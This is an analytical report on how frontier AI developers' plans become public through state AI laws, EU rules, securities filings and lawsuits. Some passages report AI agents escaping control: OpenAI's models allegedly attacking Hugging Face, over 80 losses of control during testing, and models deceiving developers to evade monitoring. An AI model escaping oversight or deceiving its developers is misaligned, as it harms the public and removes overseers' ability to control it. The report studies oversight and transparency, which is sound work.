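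The two state laws word their framework requirements slightly differently. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas RAISE requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could use RAISE's wording to reject the vaguest promises.

Both states define a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, it was arguably reportable only as deception. The EU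 Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days.

The public will learn least about internal deployment. A company's framework must explain how it assesses and manages its risks, but only the state receives the results. California's legislature removed these assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements before passing it. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" without specifying what an assessment must contain, and lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. In New York, the regulator must approve a different schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the regulator expects each summary within 30 days of the end of a quarter.

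Two EU provisions deal more directly with plans. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that a model report describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing or evaluating other models. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold. Because a developer can learn this before training ends, the Commission may know about a large training run well before the public does.

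### Redactions and confidential files

Both state laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law requires anyone to approve a redaction in advance. The unredacted text is mainly useful to investigators with the power to demand it.

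The public will struggle to obtain what regulators hold. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal deployment and certain employee reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. New York exempts incident reports and internal-deployment assessments from its own records law. These exemptions cover whole classes of report regardless of content, so a requester can't obtain one by arguing that it isn't confidential, as they might under FOIA's exemption for business information.

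California's legislature explained that these reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a gap in a company's monitoring, but a poor reason to withhold a summary that records only that the company assessed its internal models and found little risk.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. SB 53 does not provide for a similar report on internal deployment. New York's office can publish more. Its annual report, starting in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and it can write rules that require further reporting or publication.

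The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information it receives. Someone requesting a document could still invoke the public-interest override in the EU's access-to-documents regulation, but would have to overcome a developer's objection that releasing the document would help its competitors.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents the law requires, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could breach it. RAISE contains the same ban in almost identical words.

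Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so an executive's sincere statement would not qualify if the executive had ignored obvious evidence.

In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking the ban or for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban but not to the penalty. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, rising to $3 million for later ones.

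California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals 0.2% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception late in the process. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The ban may also discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk, an objection raised in the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Large developers can't avoid the subject altogether, since they have to publish frameworks and risk summaries. But if their executives give fewer frank interviews, outsiders will have fewer definite statements to compare with internal plans.

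### When a dropped commitment becomes a breach

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is large enough for all three laws to apply and has signed the EU Code. Its published framework promises that staff will test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons before anyone uses it inside the company. On 1 February 2027, its managers decide to stop this testing from 10 April. On 1 March, the company publishes a post repeating the promise. On 10 April, engineers start using a new model that nobody has tested.

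The February decision alone probably doesn't breach either state law. The 30-day deadline for publishing a change starts when a company modifies its framework, and Larkfield has only decided to modify it later. However, both laws define a framework as a company's documented protocols, which may include more than the version on its website. If Larkfield's staff rewrote the internal testing manual on 1 February, the state could argue that the company had to publish the change by 3 March.

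The March post is the first likely breach. Larkfield is still running the test, so the post may be literally true, but the ban also covers misleading statements, and most readers would expect the promise to last longer than six weeks. Managers who approved the post knowing about the decision could hardly claim good faith. If the communications team wrote it without knowing about the decision, a court would have to decide whether the managers' knowledge counted as the company's.

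If Larkfield has not formally amended its framework by 10 April, it is breaking its own rules on that date, and the state doesn't have to prove what anyone knew or intended. If it amended the framework that morning, it can say that it is following the new version and has until 10 May to publish it. The company would then be following rules the public had not seen for those 30 days, although leaving the old version on its website might itself count as misleading.

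Larkfield could have avoided most of this risk by saying nothing in March. It could then have amended the framework in April and published it on 10 May, 98 days after the managers decided on the change. It would have had to publish a justification for the change, but would not have had to disclose when the managers decided on it.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has no general ban on misleading the public about a safety framework, so the March post would mainly be evidence. Under the Code, Larkfield would have to send the AI Office its amended framework, with an explanation, within five business days. Departing from the Code is not automatically illegal, because the Code is only one way to comply with the Act. Larkfield would breach the Act if, without the test, it was no longer properly assessing and reducing the model's risks. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers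 to a formal request for information.

Larkfield might argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Act's preamble suggests that a model used only inside a company can still be covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, so the Act might apply to a model that did most of Larkfield's product development.

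### Plans outside all three laws

A plan that affects no published commitment may trigger none of these duties. The laws do not require a developer to disclose that it will keep its best model for itself, how much computing power it will move from customers to research, or when it expects to automate that research. The developer discloses a model's release date in the model report, which it can publish on the day of release.

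These laws also don't cover most corporate plans. New York will require privately held developers to list anyone who owns 5% or more, and to update the list after a material change. This would reveal a new investor, but not negotiations with a potential one. Deals with governments may be even easier to keep secret. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so an unpublished contract could override a duty to disclose.

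A thorough assessment of risk from internal deployment could still reveal something about automation, because a model that can change its successor's training code is more dangerous than one that only answers questions. But the developer largely decides what to assess, and only officials will see the summary.

### Proposals for reporting on internal deployment

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed questions that such reports should answer about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Their proposal covers any model that does privileged work, such as conducting AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the company also sells the model. Otherwise, a developer could exempt its most influential model by releasing it.

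They accept that answering every question would be costly, so they would begin with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

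Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Reports tied only to product releases would miss research uses that never led directly to a product. If Larkfield let a model change training code without a human check, its answer to the last question would reveal this within about three months, but might not reveal the decision before it took effect.

Besides the commercial and security risks described above, Charnock and colleagues concede that mandatory disclosure could make companies examine themselves less closely, for fear of having to report what they found. A company might also point to a rival's weaker safeguards to excuse its own. If significant changes were frequent, staff could end up rushing the reports. They do not estimate how much money or staff time disclosure would take, but they expect companies to spend most of it when first setting up their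 reporting.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders could not easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead regulators, who could later use the written record against them. That seems optimistic when the record is a confidential summary and the maximum penalty is $1 million. Outside inspection would be a stronger check. Charnock and colleagues cite an example from 2026, when METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of using them in-house.

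### Constitutional limits on compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually accept laws that require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. But when a law makes a company express an opinion, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few laws pass that test.

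In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court applied the stricter test to a California law that required large social media platforms to report to the Attorney General on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional. It rejected California's argument that the law only asked for facts about existing policies, reasoning that a company that defines disinformation is taking a position on a politically contested subject. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

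A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The comparison is imperfect, since SB 53 concerns the developer's own products and tests and lets it choose the thresholds. The argument is probably strongest against the duty to justify changes to a framework, which requires a developer to give reasons as well as facts.

xAI has used similar arguments against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling left the law enforceable without finally deciding whether it was constitutional. AB 2013 asks only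 for a high-level summary, which makes it easier to defend in court but less useful to anyone trying to find out what a company is planning.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026. In February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous wording can help a company defend itself under a law that requires it to follow its own documents.

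California's most serious action concerns the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced at the end of September that the state was demanding information from the company. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, because a breach of another statute can support an unfair-competition claim.

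The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. SB 53's ban covers similar statements when they concern catastrophic risk. OpenAI's spokesperson said in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

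The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but courts can count many violations under the unfair-competition law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a related false-advertising law.

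Private groups can use the unfair-competition law too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They seek a court order because only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties.

The state's case has already made some confidential information public. IBTimes UK reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

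## Disclosure to investors

US securities law, unlike the AI disclosure laws, is meant to help investors judge what a share is worth. Companies that sell shares to the public must therefore describe their spending, major contracts and ownership, but discuss safety mainly where it could affect the business. Anthropic's public offering of 19 November 2026 shows how much these rules can reveal about a frontier developer's plans.

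### From confidential draft to prospectus

A company going public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The company cannot sell shares until the statement takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. Most of the statement is the prospectus, the document written for investors. It covers the business, its finances and managers, the main risks (the "risk factors") and how the company plans to use the money it raises.

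In the section on use of proceeds, a company must give an approximate amount for each main purpose, but if it has no specific plan, it may say so and give general reasons for raising the money. The discussion of financial results is usually more informative because managers must describe known trends and large spending commitments.

Companies usually submit the first drafts of a registration statement confidentially. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and it filed publicly on 26 October. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it pitches the shares. Outsiders can then compare the drafts, much as Zhu compared safety frameworks. The SEC also releases its staff's comments and the company's replies, but no sooner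 than 20 business days after the statement takes effect. The letters about Anthropic could appear from mid-December.

A securities offering can also lead executives to say less publicly. When a Los Angeles Times columnist asked about the prospectus, Anthropic declined to comment, citing the rules on publicity during an offering (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

A listed company files annual and normally quarterly reports, and must disclose certain events within four business days. These include the departure of a top executive, a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, and a cyberattack the company judges material. The list of these events does not include starting a training run or loosening a safety framework.

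### Why a false prospectus costs more than a false blog post

Suppose Larkfield's prospectus says that engineers review every change to its training code, when a model has been making unreviewed changes for months. People who bought shares in the offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the statement. Larkfield's directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so their lawyers have a reason to check the text.

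Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price, minus any part of the fall that the company can attribute to other causes. Anthropic's offering comprised 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). Each dollar the shares fall because of a false prospectus could mean up to $980 million in damages, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

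If Larkfield publishes the same sentence in a blog post, investors have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule. They must show that the company lied deliberately or recklessly and that the lie caused their losses. Readers who own no shares can't sue under either provision.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Plans are difficult to judge by this standard because many are never carried out. The leading case, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), concerned a company that denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger. It had been in talks with the buyer since 1976, and it announced the merger in December 1978. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. Judges must weigh how likely the event was against how much it would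 matter. As signs of likelihood, the court mentioned board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations, which is much the same evidence that distinguishes a plan from a proposal. It also noted that the company could have replied "no comment".

Materiality depends on the size of the business. If Larkfield had annual sales of $5 billion, a plan to keep its best model in-house and forgo $2 billion of those sales would clearly be material. The same plan might not be material at Google's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, even if it mattered just as much to the public.

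### Vague claims and forecasts

Courts usually dismiss investors' suits over puffery, the legal term for statements too vague to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled against shareholders of the health insurer Cigna, who had relied on its general assurances about integrity and compliance. But claims about safety can be specific enough for a suit to proceed. The coal company Massey Energy had repeatedly told investors that its accident rate was better than the industry's. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the published rate was false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

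Since 1995, investors have been unable to win a private suit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, but a company going public can still invoke an older doctrine, under which specific warnings next to a forecast may keep the forecast from misleading a reasonable investor.

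| Where the false statement appears | Main claim for investors | Must they prove intent or recklessness? | Does the 1995 protection cover forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus for an initial public offering | Section 11 | No | No |
| Later annual or quarterly report | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes |
| Listed company's blog post | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Usually |
| Private company's pitch to investors | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | No |

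These rules reward companies for listing every danger they can think of. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that adequate disclosure would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. A warning that something "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it, let alone plans it.

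A warning about a risk can mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2018 Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although Google had found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that exposed users' private data. Google staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. An appeals court let shareholders sue over the omission, and the company settled for $350 million in 2024.

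### What a company may leave out

Securities law imposes no general duty to reveal plans, even material ones. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a company had not mentioned a coming international restriction on a type of fuel oil that its subsidiary stored. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an omission breaches the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Section 11 is somewhat stricter, since it also covers the omission of facts that the rules require in a registration statement.

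Companies must file some of their most important contracts, but they can black out terms that are immaterial and that they normally keep private. Since 2019 they have not needed to ask the SEC's permission first, though its staff can ask for the full text. Larkfield might therefore have to file a contract for computing power but be allowed to black out some of the technical details. It would not have to explain which models it meant to train.

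### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed more to investors about its plans to automate AI research than SB 53 or RAISE would have required it to publish. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also told investors that its models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The aim of "closing the loop" is too broad to show when Anthropic expects to achieve it or how much human checking would remain.

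Anthropic's contracts are firmer evidence because they commit money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on terms running into 2029. The SpaceX deal would cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. These commitments show that Anthropic is preparing for enormous growth, but not how it will divide the capacity between customers and research.

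The prospectus also shows why Anthropic would find it hard to stop releasing models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. It also listed political risks, including disagreements over the positions it takes or declines to take on political and social issues (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

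Anthropic told investors a good deal about who will control the company. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Anthropic also disclosed that after most of the founders leave, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee.

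Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. It also said it could not assure them it would achieve the purpose, so they would have difficulty suing it for failing to benefit humanity.

### Comparing the prospectus with Anthropic's other statements

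Anthropic has been consistent about its public purpose. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 incorporation document promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions up to 2024 referred to humanity's long-term benefit. The prospectus keeps the later purpose. Anthropic had also already said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The prospectus made clearer who could use this override. According to thezvi, it shows that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

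Anthropic's statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile with its releases and draft prospectus. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI development. Ten days later the company released Claude Opus 5.5. A draft prospectus seen by Reuters that month described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

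Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports Anthropic's explanation that its call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, not current ones. If so, the draft and the essay concern different models and don't contradict each other. As thezvi reads the public version, most of the proposed slowdown depends on the whole industry taking part, so Anthropic had not promised investors or anyone else that it would slow down alone. Someone who read only headlines about the essay could easily have expected more restraint.

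On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors five weeks earlier, among the risk factors. The prospectus gave protecting the model's weights from theft as a reason, and Amodei's essay added improvements to alignment. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule, but accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

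Anthropic told the public more about its safety spending than it told investors in the draft. It had said in September that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Wang and Soni report that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, although it described the work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. Perhaps the company didn't consider the amount material, or didn't want to defend a precise number under section 11.

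### OpenAI, xAI and the companies around them

OpenAI remains private and does not have to file annual or quarterly reports. When a private company raises money under the usual exemption, it files a short notice that gives the amount sold and names its executives and directors, but does not include a business plan. Its investors may receive much more information under confidentiality agreements.

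OpenAI confidentially filed for a public offering in June 2026 and expects to list by early 2027, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. If it abandons the offering, it does not have to publish its draft filings. In September, Altman said that safety concerns made this a bad time to go public. Hindustan Times noted that OpenAI had previously indicated it would probably not be ready until 2027, so safety may not have been the only reason for waiting.

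Outsiders can learn something about private developers from the filings of their publicly traded partners. Microsoft's report for the quarter ending in September 2025 showed that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, reports that SpaceX's prospectus included details of its computing deal with Anthropic while Anthropic was still private.

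SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and has the same reporting duties as Anthropic. Wang and Soni counted about 38 pages of risk factors in its prospectus, compared with roughly 80 in Anthropic's draft, though page counts are a poor measure of candour. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so it has to disclose xAI's plans only if they are important to a much larger business. The same problem applies to the AI divisions of Google and Meta, which have long been public companies.

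### SEC cases over false claims about AI

The SEC has punished companies for inventing or exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 after claiming for several years that it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, a capability it had never built. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants. Presto had said its system eliminated the need for human order-taking, although workers abroad were helping to complete most orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and weak finances.

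Neither company was a frontier developer, and both cases concerned what a product could already do, which investigators can check far more easily than a company's intentions. The SEC has fined one company that now develops frontier models, though not over AI. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $100 million because, for more than two years after learning that its users' data had been misused, it described such misuse as only a possibility.

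## Documents released through lawsuits

If a lawsuit against an AI developer goes ahead, the plaintiff can make the company hand over internal records. The plaintiff could be a shareholder suing over a misleading prospectus, a rival, an author, a former partner or anyone else with a valid legal claim. Lawsuits have made public AI developers' private messages, strategy papers and a co-founder's diary, none of which the disclosure laws would have covered.

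### How a private file becomes a public exhibit

Suppose a chip supplier sues Larkfield, the invented developer, for breaking a promise to buy hardware for its next training run. Larkfield will first ask the judge to dismiss the claim. If the claim survives, the supplier can use discovery to demand any document relevant to the dispute, as long as the demand is proportionate to what is at stake. Its lawyers can also question Larkfield's executives under oath and subpoena records from other companies. Larkfield may withhold confidential conversations with its lawyers, but it can't withhold a document just because it is embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

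Instead, the judge normally issues a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and what they may do with them. Larkfield could mark its training schedule for lawyers only, to keep the supplier's executives from seeing it. Most documents never reach the public, because the two sides exchange them directly and don't file them with the court.

A document usually becomes public when a lawyer attaches it to a court filing or shows it at trial. The developer can ask the judge to seal it, but in California's federal courts it must give compelling reasons if the document bears on the merits of the case. Protecting a trade secret usually qualifies, but avoiding bad publicity does not.

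Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went through each of these stages. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed a motion with many passages redacted, including much of its account of the 2017 funding talks with Musk. The judge allowed the sealing in January 2026 but said she would reconsider it for any document used at trial. Her ruling quoted the still-sealed journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk’s best evidence*, 2026). Within days, more of the journal had appeared in newly unsealed filings, according to *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026). By May, lawyers were questioning Brockman about it in front of a jury.

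### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He first sued in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He alleged that Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had used money meant for a charity to build a business for private gain. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that Musk wanted both men removed, OpenAI's nonprofit status restored and up to $134 billion paid to its charitable arm.

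OpenAI answered that its nonprofit was still in control, that Musk's donations had come with no promise to avoid a for-profit arm, and that he was trying to slow down a competitor of his own company, xAI. Only two of his 26 original claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, reached trial. He dropped the fraud claims just before trial, although a private admission of dishonesty would have mattered most for those claims.

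### What the founders wrote and what the public heard

The judge's January ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), sets out much of the private record by date. A judge deciding such a motion must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing it, here Musk, so her account is not a finding that anyone lied. The founders used "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

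| Date | Private record | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Brockman asks in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Altman tells Musk that he remains enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure | Since December 2015, OpenAI has described itself as a nonprofit with no need to generate a financial return |
| 6 November 2017 | Brockman writes that he and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, "truly want the b-corp" | Unchanged |
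| January 2018 | Brockman tells Musk that OpenAI will try its best to remain a nonprofit | Unchanged |
| March and April 2018 | Altman tells Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and services | A new charter says OpenAI expects to need substantial resources, but does not mention a for-profit arm |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary | Unchanged |
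| March 2019 | OpenAI finishes setting up the subsidiary | OpenAI announces it and says that investors' returns will have a cap |

The public therefore learned of the subsidiary 16 months after Brockman wrote that he wanted something like it. OpenAI stated in its motion that it decided in 2018 to create one, so for some months its public description left out a plan it had already made. This looks more like confidentiality than contradiction, because the description was still accurate. OpenAI was a nonprofit and had not publicly promised to operate without a for-profit arm.

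At least one informed reader, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, saw a conflict when Altman's hardware plan reached the company in March 2018. He wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan, and couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. The email came from Microsoft's files, which Musk's lawyers could search because Musk had sued Microsoft too.

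### The passages around the quotations

The day after the ruling, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which change the meaning of the most damaging line. On 6 November, Brockman had written that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about a secret plan. But in the next lines he drafts a different statement, saying that the founders have concerns and want to see how much money they can raise.

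OpenAI says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. They never accepted. On this reading, Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make a promise he might break.

Some passages still raise concerns when read in context. In the same entry, Brockman predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

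Musk's side had also trimmed a quotation about Musk. It said in its filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor", and the judge repeated this in the ruling. In the full notes of the September 2017 call, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to something that was essentially philanthropic and also "B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). He added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. Each side chose extracts that helped its case, but each could also answer the other, so readers got a fuller record than a single leak would normally provide.

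### Musk's own for-profit company

Other records, which OpenAI (2024) selected and published during the lawsuit, show that Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI well before he objected to one. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk wrote to Altman that it was probably better to have a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit". In July 2017, Brockman emailed him a timetable under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of the year and a for-profit research and hardware business from 2018. Musk replied that he had a tentative plan of his own to discuss.

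On 15 September 2017, Musk registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the proposed new structure. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI, had reported that he was fairly firm about owning 50 to 60% of it. The co-founders refused to give him control. On 20 September he emailed them to say that they should leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

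OpenAI chose these documents and had an incentive to pick ones unflattering to Musk. But the registration is a formal company record, and Musk wrote several of the emails himself. The documents weaken his claim that creating a for-profit arm was in itself a betrayal, but do less to weaken his complaint that the others kept pursuing one without him while assuring him they would not.

### The verdict of May 2026

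After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May, and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

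The cut-off for the charitable-trust claim was August 2021. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the jury found Musk had known of the conduct by 2021. The jury therefore did not think that whatever the founders concealed in 2017 had stayed hidden from him until 2023, as he claimed.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) noted that this may be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Months later, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) still described the appeal as one Musk had vowed to file. The notice of appeal that xAI filed in July belongs to a separate trade-secret case. Losing parties in federal court often can't appeal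 until the judge has dealt with every claim, and Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were left for a later phase. No appeal court had ruled on the verdict by early December 2026.

### Whether a diary can reveal a company's plan

Brockman confirmed under oath that he wrote the journal, so it easily passes authenticity, the first of the five tests for a real gap. Its completeness is less certain, because Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages and the public has seen mainly the passages that one side or the other wanted to use.

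Authority is harder to establish, because Brockman was one of OpenAI's leaders but could not have changed its structure alone. His thoughts about becoming a billionaire are evidence only about him, but some entries are closer to minutes than to a diary. In the notes of 6 November, Altman says that if the other two will not be happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp", while Sutskever says that he could be happy either way. These notes are fair evidence of what three of the four founders were considering.

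The November entries probably fail the third test, which separates plans from proposals. They rank three options: a b-corp with suitable control, a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to start something else. Someone with a settled plan would be unlikely to list alternatives, and even the entry headed "our plan" includes the word "maybe". The August 2018 draft terms are much better evidence of a plan than anything in the journal.

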